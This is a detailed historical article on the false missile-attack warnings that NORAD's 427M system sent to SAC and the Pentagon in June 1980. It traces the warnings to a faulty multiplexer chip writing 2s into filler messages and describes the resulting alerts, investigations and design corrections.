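# The June 1980 NORAD false missile alerts

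## How NORAD passed missile warnings to other command posts

On 3 and 6 June 1980, screens at US military command posts showed Soviet nuclear missiles heading for the United States, though none had been launched. A communications device had put false numbers into messages from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that watched for missile attacks. US bomber crews started their engines before officers had determined that the warning was false.

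NORAD sent those messages to three other posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and its alternate (ANMCC) at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. NORAD judged whether North America was under attack, and SAC commanded forces that would respond. Because separate commands did these jobs, every warning had to travel from NORAD to screens elsewhere. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked officers and civilians across the Pentagon whether one command should do both jobs. Everyone they asked wanted the jobs kept apart, though hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

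### From sensor to screen

A land-based Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) could arrive sooner and, as Hart and Goldwater (1980) pointed out in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that such short flight times required a "semi-automated" system to combine the readings of many sensors, and that its automated parts would sometimes mislead. To catch those errors, the Pentagon relied on what it called "human safeguards", officers who judged the data before anyone took irreversible action.

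Satellites with infrared sensors would detect a launch first, from the heat of the rocket motor. Radars on the ground would then track the missile. PAVE PAWS, a radar built to detect SLBMs, would find those coming from the Atlantic or Pacific within minutes of launch, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. ICBMs would come into range of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) several minutes later, and another radar, PARCS, would pick them up near the end of their flight. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes from the satellites and about 15 from BMEWS.

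Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one kind of detector is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time. Either kind can still give a false reading alone. In 1960, for example, a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Hart and Goldwater called the pairing of the two methods a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the system.

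The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three, SAC, the NMCC and the ANMCC. Duty officers there therefore had two separate displays of any SLBM attack, one computed from the sensor data and one from NORAD. If the two displays disagreed, there was a fault on one of the data paths.

The officers had less information about ICBMs, because BMEWS and the remaining radars sent their data only to NORAD, and the other posts relied on NORAD to pass it on. The satellites' direct feed should still have shown the officers whether any missiles had been launched, but they had no independent radar data to compare with NORAD's count.

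### The multiplexer and the filler message

Inside the mountain, the data passed through a computer system called 427M. The system consisted of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. One segment processed the warning data. Another handled all messages in and out, so GAO considered it the most critical part of the system. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed for real-time work, and 427M was running five years late.

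The multiplexer was part of the communications system. It formatted the main computers' results as messages and sent them to the other command posts, whose screens displayed them automatically. It played no part in determining whether missiles were coming.

NORAD continuously sent a filler message to the three US command posts and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa so that everyone could check that the circuits worked. Without it, an idle line would have looked the same as a broken one. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs.

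Testing the lines with messages in the same format as real warnings made some sense, because it exercised the circuits that would carry a real warning. But only the digits distinguished a test from a report of a nuclear attack. If a component wrote a 2 instead of a 0, screens at the receiving command posts showed missiles.

NORAD's own staff could not see the false warnings going to other command posts. In the Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown explained to Carter that their warning screen received its data by a different route, which bypassed the multiplexer. An officer at SAC who telephoned Cheyenne Mountain about missiles on the display would therefore reach someone whose own screen showed none. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD "had no way of knowing what was being transmitted to other command posts." GAO blamed the June failures partly on insufficient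 software checks on outgoing warnings.

### The three levels of conference

When a sensor or screen showed a possible missile launch, the command posts discussed it in a formal conference call. The lowest level of call, the Missile Display Conference, was routine. According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the NMCC brought the NORAD and SAC command posts onto the line. The director then told everyone whether the launch threatened North America.

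If NORAD's commander thought that a threat was possible, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it also set off measures to protect forces. Crews would, for example, prepare an airborne command post for takeoff, an aircraft from which commanders could direct forces if an attack destroyed their headquarters on the ground. A Missile Attack Conference, the highest level, would add the President. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each had taken place:

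| Conference | 1979 | 1980, to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

By mid-1980, no Missile Attack Conference had ever taken place. The 3,703 routine calls averaged about four a day in 1979 and nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The senators gave no reason for the rise. Some of these calls merely accompanied a change in a sensor's position or settings. Others occurred because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also detected natural sources of heat.

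The 147 calls about possible threats averaged roughly two a week. Real missiles prompted some of them. The Soviet Union made some 50 to 60 test launches a year, by Brown's figure, and duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless.

NORAD spokesmen told the senators that one of NORAD's own computers or communications devices might send out false data two or three times a year. This was an estimate from memory, because nobody had kept records of such errors before June 1980.

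One of the few Threat Assessment Conferences took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of an SLBM launch. At four in the morning, the NMCC added William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to the call. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described the "very chilling experience" of hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. (The SIOP was the US nuclear war plan.) The duty officer considered a higher-level call but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

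The March 1980 conference concerned real missiles. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Brzezinski the next day that Soviet forces had launched four SLBMs from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and that the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Nothing outside NORAD caused the other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. GAO lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980, but Brown's memorandum of the following day mentions only a Missile Display Conference, so the senators' total of four looks right.

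### Why SAC alerted its crews first

Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and their refuelling tankers on any indication of missile attack, without waiting for any of these conferences. The crews went to their aircraft, started the engines and waited for orders.

In the 1950s and 1960s SAC kept some of its nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so an attack on their bases could not have destroyed the whole force. By 1980 the bombers were kept on the ground. Brown told Carter that warning had become good enough for them to take off in time, but that, as a "necessary consequence", SAC had to raise their alert status on any warning indication, however unlikely it might look afterwards. An SLBM fired from near the coast would leave very few minutes for takeoff, and the aircraft could be lost if a controller spent them checking the display. Starting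 the engines needlessly did little harm by comparison, and crews practised the drill often. SAC sometimes took the same precaution over a real Soviet test launch if it stayed ambiguous for long enough.

This makes sense as a way to save bombers. Hart and Goldwater defended it as prudent, and noted that many more steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders, lay between starting the engines and an attack mission. The weakness was that SAC's officers had to alert the crews even if NORAD's figures disagreed with the sensors' direct readings, so a single wrong digit from NORAD was enough to trigger an alert. The officers had both sets of data on the same boards and could have compared them almost at once.

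### The false alert of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, seven months before the June alerts, the same command posts had seen a far more convincing false attack. Software that simulated a Soviet missile attack got into the regular warning display. NORAD was still testing 427M software on the live computers in Cheyenne Mountain. It had asked for a separate test machine but had not received the money.

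Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls those reports a distortion. No one ever established exactly what happened. A review board investigated for four months, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger, told the Air Force Chief of Staff that even the final test, in February 1980, had not reproduced the failure (Hartinger, 1980). Human error, computer error and a combination of the two all remained possible.

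Brown's account for Carter, which reached the White House with Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, says NORAD staff could not immediately tell the display of more than 200 incoming SLBMs from a real attack. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC saw from the direct feeds that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and that the radars had detected no SLBMs. Brown wrote that it took less than six minutes to conclude firmly that there was no attack; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

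By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which the President was to direct a nuclear war, had also taken off without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. This is hard to reconcile with SAC's instruction to alert its bombers on any indication, and Brown did not explain the apparent discrepancy.

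Test data was treated as real twice more in March 1980, with much milder results. On 5 March the computer at a new PAVE PAWS radar, not yet in service, identified a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, following a mistaken order, set a switch to the wrong position and sent out test data as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), each error led to a Missile Display Conference, but no forces reacted. NORAD had notified all participants in the second test 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open to them.

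A simulated attack is dangerous because it is designed to look real. The November data also entered the system early enough to appear on NORAD's own screen, so NORAD and the other command posts all saw the same plausible raid. In June, a hardware fault in the multiplexer produced stray digits that followed no attack plan. They appeared only in outgoing messages, where NORAD's staff could not see them.

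NORAD eventually dealt with the problem of test data by moving its tests to a separate facility, which cost $16 million and began work in September 1980. That would not have fixed a failing component in the live system. Brown told Carter on 7 June that improper testing could not account for the new alerts, which therefore "weaken further my confidence in the computer system."

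## The alert of 3 June 1980

Six days before the alert, on 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2020 missiles for six seconds, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. At almost the same moment, the screen at the ANMCC showed 9000. NORAD and the NMCC saw nothing. The numbers disappeared too quickly for anyone to alert forces, but NORAD began a technical inquiry. Brown described the incident to Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June. The public did not learn of the incident until the National Security Archive published a heavily censored copy of the memorandum in 2012.

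*3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive), a July 1980 chronology of the alerts by NORAD's staff, treats the May error as a small version of what happened on 3 June.

### Thirty-three minutes

The sources disagree about when the alert began. Senators Hart and Goldwater put the first false display at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Borning (1987) gives the same moment in local time at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, 1:26 a.m. The time in NORAD's chronology is 0525. If that is Greenwich time, the display appeared at 1:25 a.m. in Washington, about an hour earlier than the other two sources put it.

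The intervals between events are more reliable. Brown and NORAD's staff both put the end of the last conference 32 minutes after the first false display, so the table combines their times.

| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 SLBMs, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC has alerted its air crews, who go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
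| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The NMCC's screen shows 200 SLBMs |
| 14 | The NMCC's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference; soon afterwards the screen there shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 15 | NORAD's command director judges the data false |
| 18 | The false displays stop |
| 24 | The NMCC's duty officer convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
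| 26 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

At first only SAC saw signs of missiles. Hart and Goldwater wrote that SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which replied that it had no sign of a launch. None of the other official accounts mentions this call.

Two weeks later, Stars and Stripes (1980), a newspaper for the US forces, described the alert in a feature from SAC's headquarters. Someone in the command post suspected that NORAD's warning was wrong, and within 15 seconds a member of the duty team had typed a request for direct readings from the sensors. None had detected anything, and the PAVE PAWS radar in Massachusetts had found no missile rising off the East Coast. The article, which drew on a SAC briefing, credited SAC's team with recognising the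 error first. In his memorandum of 13 June, Brown gave a more cautious figure of two to three minutes for officers at the command posts to recognise the false indication.

By either estimate, the bomber crews were on their way while officers were still finding out that the warning was false. SAC's controller had to alert the crews on any indication of an attack, so he did so despite doubts about the display.

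SAC's screen then cleared, and SAC's commander ordered the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft. Hart and Goldwater place this order before the 2020 ICBMs appeared. No account mentions a second order to start engines, although the new figure was ten times the one that had sent the crews to their aircraft. SAC's officers had evidently stopped believing the NORAD messages on their screen.

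The NMCC's screen showed no threat for the first 12 minutes. By then, SAC had already alerted its crews and told them to turn their engines off again. According to NORAD's chronology, the NMCC registered some missiles four minutes before SAC's first false display, but as "non-threat" missiles, which called for no response.

### What the forces did

The order to start engines went to the crews of SAC's bombers, its refuelling tankers and the aircraft that would have directed its forces after an attack. None of SAC's aircraft taxied or took off. NORAD did not launch any fighters or notify their crews, though ten fighters had taken off during the false alert the previous November.

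The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the President's aircraft for a nuclear war, did taxi into takeoff position. According to a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June and that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon, its crew at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, heard of a large number of SLBMs and automatically began to prepare for an emergency launch. By the time the aircraft was in position, the SLBMs had disappeared from the NMCC's screens, and the senior watch officer there told the crew to hold. The fact sheet gives no times, but the NMCC's screens showed no SLBMs until the twelfth minute, so the aircraft probably reached its takeoff position after that.

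Pacific Command's airborne command post, an EC-135 known as Blue Eagle, took off from Hawaii within seven minutes, according to an extract from the command's official history published by the National Security Archive. Pacific Command cancelled the emergency launch, but the crew stayed in the air for about three and a half hours on a routine airborne alert.

According to the fuller text of Brown's memorandum of 7 June, Pacific Command launched the aircraft because the NMCC had convened a Threat Assessment Conference. In 2012 the National Security Archive called the reasons for this launch mysterious. The President's aircraft stayed on the ground because an officer at the NMCC stopped it, and nobody seems to have sent Hawaii a similar order in time.

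The documents conflict over whether Blue Eagle took off before or after NORAD denied that there was an attack. Brown mentions the launch first and NORAD's assessment second, while Hart and Goldwater wrote that the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. Both accounts could be right if the crew received the order in about the 26th minute and needed seven minutes to get airborne, since NORAD's formal denial would have come while they were preparing to leave. NORAD's command director had judged the data false more than ten minutes earlier.

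There is much less evidence about missile and submarine crews. On 18 June the *New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone to a "higher state of alert" and that submarine crews had received word of the warning. The National Security Archive, which summarised the article, noted that the Pentagon's fact sheet on the June alerts contains neither detail. Brown's memoranda to Carter and the senators' report do not mention them either. The newspaper may still have been right, because these papers concentrate on aircraft and a message to missile crews may have seemed too routine to include.

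Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, wrote that missile launch officers received notice to stand by for launch orders. Wright gave no source, and none of the official accounts from 1980 mentions such a notice.

On 4 June the Pentagon drew up a short summary for the chairmen of the two armed services committees in Congress, with less detail than it gave the President. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski told Carter that the text was "usable as a contingency press release if the incident leaks." The summary mentioned the engines and the takeoff in the Pacific but not the President's aircraft, and it stated that the overall US defence posture had not changed.

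The air crews were on alert for about half an hour, but when the Pentagon announced the incident on 5 June, the alert was described as much shorter. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'*, aircraft had been on alert for three minutes, and the alert was over before word could reach Carter or Brown. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, gave the Secretary of State the same figure on 10 June, three days after Brown had described an alert of 33 minutes to the President. The figure may have come from the time the officers took to recognise the false data, which was roughly three minutes.

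### Why the officers disbelieved their screens

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The most important of the three reasons they gave was that the sensors had detected no missiles. Brown explained to Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's figures, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

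The numbers also did not fit a real attack. The count of SLBMs rose from two to 200 in 18 seconds, and then the missiles disappeared from the display. A few minutes later, SAC's screen showed 2020 ICBMs. About a quarter of an hour after the first false display, the NMCC's screen showed that all 220 of its ICBMs had landed. An ICBM needed twice that long to reach the United States, and the officers reading the screen in the Pentagon had felt no impacts.

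Finally, NORAD was supposed to send every command post the same information, but the displays at SAC and the NMCC showed different numbers of missiles at different times, and those at the ANMCC showed none. NORAD's own screen, whose data bypassed the faulty device, also showed none.

Officers could safely dismiss the warning because the direct sensor feeds showed no attack, and a large attack that neither the satellites nor the radars could detect was close to impossible. The other reasons were weaker, since an enemy might attack in an unexpected way, and a fault on one line could make the posts disagree during a real attack. The odd numbers still made the officers more confident.

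### Why the duty officer raised the call

On 3 June the command posts moved to a Threat Assessment Conference nine minutes after NORAD's command director had judged the data false, and about six minutes after the false displays had disappeared. Normally NORAD's commander had to see a possible threat before they took that step. If everyone thought the data false, it is hard to explain why the alert went that far.

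Hart and Goldwater wrote that the NMCC's duty officer convened the conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Some evidence supports this. According to Brown, the call was raised together with a request for NORAD's assessment. The conference ended within about three minutes of NORAD's formal answer. Stars and Stripes also describes the alert ending in a telephone conference, in which a SAC general and the ranking duty officers at NORAD and the Pentagon followed an established procedure and agreed that there had never been a real threat.

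Still, the senators' explanation is too generous. They wrote that under the rules, a Missile Display Conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. The duty officer could have asked for that judgement without bringing in more senior people. NORAD had also rejected the data at least twice before its formal denial. When similar false numbers appeared on 6 June, the command posts handled them without the higher conference, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes that incident as "contained below" it.

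Raising the call to a Threat Assessment Conference also carried risk. Under White House notification procedures, it would immediately become a Missile Attack Conference if NORAD assessed the threat as medium or high. NORAD was very unlikely to do so on 3 June. But the conference, supposedly meant to end the alert, did send Blue Eagle into the air, the only takeoff of the night.

There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that a checklist may have required the duty officer to raise the call to a higher conference, whatever the officer thought of the numbers. In Brown's sequence of events, the officer raised it after the screen had shown 220 ICBMs as landed. NORAD's chronology makes this explanation less convincing, because it has the officer raising the call several minutes after the last false figures had disappeared.

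The same chronology contains a hint of the other explanation. NORAD turned off its outgoing data between the 18th and 24th minutes, and the notes on the Threat Assessment Conference include a reference to an attempt "to duplicate situation." Perhaps someone wanted to see whether the false numbers would return when the data resumed, and to have senior officers on the line in case they did. The notes do not show whether the attempt was connected to the decision to raise the call.

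Confusion may explain as much as any of these. In the 28th minute, with the conference almost over, the US Atlantic Command reported signs of SLBMs. NORAD's staff recorded the report as incorrect, and no other account explains it. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that came just after stray data, while everyone was still looking for the fault.

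The senators also doubted that a checklist could cover every situation, or that the controllers' training had taught them when to rely on their own judgement instead. The officers on 3 June quickly recognised that the warning was false, but they took about half an hour to agree formally that it was over. During that time they took a precaution against an attack, although none of them appears to have believed one was under way.

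## The 6 June alert and the search for the fault

NORAD had been looking for a fault since the false displays of 28 May. On 4 June, the day after the first alert, its engineers analysed recordings of the data and installed a program change to recognise the error if it returned and stop the false data from going out. The National Security Archive's copy of NORAD's chronology calls this change a "software trap". The engineers also returned the computers to their 3 June configuration. According to Hart and Goldwater, the engineers hoped to reproduce the error and trace its source.

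The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2000 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. Within seconds the NMCC's screen showed 6 missiles and the ANMCC's showed 2020. The senators put the first display at 3:38 p.m. Washington time, but NORAD's chronology gives the time as 1949, which would be 3:49 p.m. in Washington if it is Greenwich time.

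About two minutes later, SAC sounded its alarm, and air crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. The NMCC's duty officer convened a Missile Display Conference at about the same time. NORAD formally denied that there was an attack three and a half minutes after the first display, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June, and the conference ended half a minute later. Neither the President's aircraft nor Blue Eagle in Hawaii moved this time.

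GAO lists a Threat Assessment Conference for that day. This is probably a mistake, because the White House and Department of Defense memoranda and NORAD's chronology record no call at that level.

SAC's alert lasted about 15 minutes, ending 17 minutes after the first false display and 13 minutes after the conference was over. SAC soon told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft. False numbers kept appearing until about the 14th minute while NORAD searched for their source, so SAC probably wanted to see the screens stay clear before it let the crews go. Bartholomew told the Secretary of State that each false alarm had lasted about three minutes. That was roughly how long NORAD took to deny the attack on 6 June, but the crews waited much longer.

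It is harder to explain why SAC alerted the crews at all. Everyone knew by then that NORAD's messages could report missiles that did not exist. On 4 June Brzezinski had sent Carter a Pentagon summary reporting that a secure telephone line now connected the command posts at all times, so that they could override false computer data more quickly. But during the search for the fault, SAC's controller still had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack.

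NORAD had little choice about where to look for the fault, because its separate test facility would not open until September. But it could have asked SAC to disregard the suspect messages during the search. In March, an operator in Australia had sent out test data as real, and advance notice and an open voice line were enough to keep forces from reacting.

### Twos in place of zeros

Brown's memorandum of 7 June gives the numbers that appeared in all three incidents, including the six-second one on 28 May:

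| Date | SAC | NMCC | ANMCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2020 | none | 9000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; later 2020 | 200, then 220 | none |
| 6 June | 2000 | 6 | 2020 |

The multiplexer randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s in the filler messages sent to one command post or another. If 000 became 002, the screen showed 2 missiles, and if it became 200, the screen showed 200. SAC's count could jump from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds because a 2 had appeared in a different position.

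Hart and Goldwater identify the suspect chip as a 74175. In the standard 7400 series of logic chips, a 74175 is a register that stores four bits, each a one or a zero. The official reports do not trace the fault to a particular bit, but the pattern of 2s suggests a simple mechanism.

Four bits can represent a decimal digit. From left to right they stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010. If the chip's third storage cell wrongly output a 1, a 0 would become a 2. An intermittent fault would change only some of the zeros. This would account for five of the seven false numbers (2, 200, 220, 2000 and 2020).

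The exceptions are the 6 at the NMCC on 6 June and the 9000 at the ANMCC on 28 May. In binary, a 6 is 0110 and a 9 is 1001, so each differs from zero in two bits. In the 9, the bit that would change a 0 to a 2 is correct, and two other bits are wrong. Brown reported both numbers to Carter but, in the same memorandum, blamed all the false displays on "random 2's".

Perhaps the NMCC's computer added up several spaces in the message, so that three 2s made 6. This explains 9000 less well, because reaching that total would take at least five numbers made up of 2s and zeros. More likely, other cells in the chip sometimes failed too. The four cells of a 74175 share a clock signal that controls when they store new data, so a disturbance in that signal could affect any of them. A fault elsewhere on the circuit board might have had the same effect.

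### How certain was the diagnosis?

The evidence pointed strongly to the multiplexer, the device that turned the main computer's results into messages. NORAD's staff noted that the computers had been in the same configuration in all three incidents, and that the command posts had received different numbers at different times. Brown told Carter on 13 June that neither the sensors nor NORAD's main computer had ever indicated an attack. The false numbers must therefore have entered the data after the main computer had processed it. NORAD's own screen, which did not depend on the multiplexer, stayed clear throughout.

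It was much harder to show which part of the multiplexer had failed. The assistant secretary responsible for command and communications told Brown in a 14 June memorandum that a task force of outside computer experts had gone to NORAD on 11 and 12 June. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the memorandum, the experts thought a particular integrated circuit was the most likely cause but were not completely sure. A few days later the assistant secretary told the press about the 46-cent chip, and that has been the usual explanation since.

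Investigators found silver tarnish on the chip's pins. Tarnish can weaken an electrical contact, which might have explained why the fault came and went. Texas Instruments, Ford Aerospace, Hauser Labs in Boulder and the chemical laboratories of the Air Force Academy all investigated and concluded that tarnish had not contributed. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, still concluded that the 74175 chip had caused the June failures. The senators list these findings in an appendix without giving the evidence for them.

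In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had tested the suspected circuit and could not make it fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive sees a conflict with the senators' statement that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June, and suggests that later attempts to reproduce it may have failed. That seems right, but the two statements may also differ because Brown was writing about tests of one suspected circuit, while on 6 June the error came back with the whole system running. That showed that the fault was still there but not which part caused it.

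Brown sent his next account, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), to Carter in August. By then the analysis had "all but convinced" the Air Force command responsible for the system and the outside experts that this circuit had failed. The people who had examined the chip could not explain what had physically gone wrong inside it, so the statement in Pacific Command's official history for 1980 that the part wore out looks like a guess.

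The search turned up other defects. The Air Force's communications command checked more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors. Another team reset and partly rewired the system's 5-volt and 12-volt power supplies. 7400-series chips run on 5 volts, and an unsteady supply can make a working chip give wrong outputs. The senators do not connect the power supplies with the false alerts, and there is no direct evidence that the supplies caused them. But when a chip fails in the system and then works on the test bench, there is reason to suspect the equipment around it as well.

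A bad chip remains the most probable explanation. But the bigger concern for preventing another alert was the 427M system's 552 circuit boards of generally similar design, any of which might fail in the same way. All were of commercial rather than military quality. Brown called them the system's "primary vulnerability" and told Carter that NORAD could not quickly redesign and replace them. NORAD therefore had to make sure that the next failure did not display false missiles on anyone's screen.

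### The design faults and the corrections

Brown named two causes besides the failed circuit. NORAD's programs did not check outgoing data well enough, and its staff could not see what they were sending. He wrote that dealing with any one of the three before June would have prevented the false alerts or let the officers resolve them faster. He could also have named the format of the filler message, since one wrong digit was enough to turn the message into a report of an attack.

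The system did have simple error checks, but it removed and recalculated them as it passed messages from one component to the next. This defeats much of their purpose, because a check calculated after a component corrupts a message will match the corrupted message.

NORAD soon arranged for the checks to stay with each message all the way to the receiving computers. Brown still thought it "highly likely" that a repeat of the June failure would put some false messages on the screens, because the circuit had produced errors in bursts. Bursts can get past the simplest kind of check, a parity bit, which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It catches a single wrong bit but misses two, so it could catch a 0 that had become a 2, which differs by one bit, but not one that had become a 6 or a 9, which differ by two.

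The remedy was a cyclic redundancy code. The sending computer treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special form of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result does not match. This catches nearly all bursts of errors if the sender calculates the code before the data reach the faulty part. The engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman helped NORAD design and verify the code. Brown expected the work to keep the 427M out of full operation for another three months, but the senators listed it as complete by October.

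In the meantime, NORAD sent its warnings through the Mission Essential Backup Unit, a standby computer it had switched to after the 6 June alert. This machine used completely different hardware and software, avoided the multiplexer, and sent the same information to every command post. However, NORAD's staff lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

NORAD also changed the filler message so that it reported only the condition of the communications system and had no spaces for numbers of missiles. It installed a display of its outgoing messages. Monitors on the lines to SAC and the NMCC set off an alarm in Cheyenne Mountain whenever a missile warning went out, so the crew there could now check the warning and telephone the receiving post if it was false. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every outgoing warning.

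Of the changes, a new instruction for SAC's duty officer would have made the most difference to the bomber crews. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' direct readings before alerting the crews. SAC's staff had made this comparison within minutes on 3 June, but under the old rule they still had to send the crews out.

On 12 June the Joint Chiefs' director of operations sent similar new procedures to the commands in the Atlantic, Europe and the Pacific, to NORAD and to the President's airborne command post, and he went over them in a conference call the next day. According to Pacific Command's history, commands were no longer to raise their readiness or move forces in response to NORAD's data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. That rule would have kept Blue Eagle on the ground on 3 June.

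These corrections did not depend on investigators having blamed the right chip. Whichever part had failed, the new filler message contained no missile counts to corrupt, and the new rule had SAC look at the sensors first. But that rule makes SAC more dependent on the direct feeds. If those feeds failed during a real attack, officers would lose time deciding whether to believe NORAD alone. This may be why the senators wrote that the rule applied under "most conditions" rather than always.

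### Divided command and slow procurement

Hart and Goldwater found the management of the warning system "disturbing", although they had no evidence that it had contributed to the June alerts. NORAD's commander controlled the system's operation, but other parts of the Air Force managed most of the equipment. SAC ran the sensors, the Air Force Communications Command ran the computers and communications, and the Air Force Systems Command developed new equipment. The Aerospace Defense Command, the US part of NORAD, kept only the command post and the job of interpreting the data.

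The senators traced this arrangement to the decline of air defence. The Air Force had spent ten years cutting its defences against bombers, and Congress had pressed it to shrink the headquarters that managed them. That headquarters also handled missile warning, so its duties were scattered too, even though missile warning had become more important. The senators recommended putting the equipment and its funding under one commander, while keeping the assessment of an attack separate from the response to it.

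The senators also criticised the way the military bought computers. Under the Brooks Act of 1965, the Pentagon had to approve the need for a new computer, the Office of Management and Budget had to approve the money, and the General Services Administration had to authorise the purchase. The first and last approvals took six to nine months each, and buying the equipment and getting it to work could take another five years. The senators complained that the Pentagon had to follow the same procedures for missile-warning computers as for payroll computers. They wanted an exemption, and pointed out that the Pentagon had obtained approval for NORAD's test facility in under two months once senior officials treated it as urgent.

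In December 1980 Representative Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations and after whom the law was named, asked GAO to investigate. He wrote that a Senate report had alluded to procurement as one of the primary causes of the failures. This overstated the senators' case, since they had argued only that the procurement rules delayed better equipment.

GAO found no evidence that the procurement rules caused either the alerts or the long delays to 427M. NORAD took 34 months to get from its request to a contract, which was normal. Putting the system into service was expected to take another 121 months, compared with about 30 for a typical project. GAO blamed the order to use standard military computers and a management structure with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of GAO's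 testimony to Congress, added that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of the major false alerts.

GAO's account of the delays to 427M is convincing. It does not show that the procurement rules were harmless in general, because GAO had little time and did not review them as a whole. GAO also conceded that the paperwork might need streamlining. Both investigations reached the same main conclusion, that too many organisations had managed parts of the system and none had managed all of it.

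Pentagon officials called GAO's criticism exaggerated and argued that backup computers would keep the warning system running if the main ones failed, according to the 1981 press report *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*. Other government officials told the same newspaper that the backup was antiquated and left gaps in which a real attack could go unnoticed.

Four years later the head of GAO, Charles Bowsher, reported to Congress that fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities had cost more than $16 million (Bowsher 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). Nearly all of this must have gone on the separate test facility, since GAO had earlier said that the facility alone cost $16 million.

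Bowsher testified that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the alerts of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped." He did not say how many there had been or what caused them. In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs had exempted the warning system from the requirement to use standard military computers, yet the old machines were still running. The Pentagon had promised to replace them by 1987 but now expected new ones in 1992 at the earliest.

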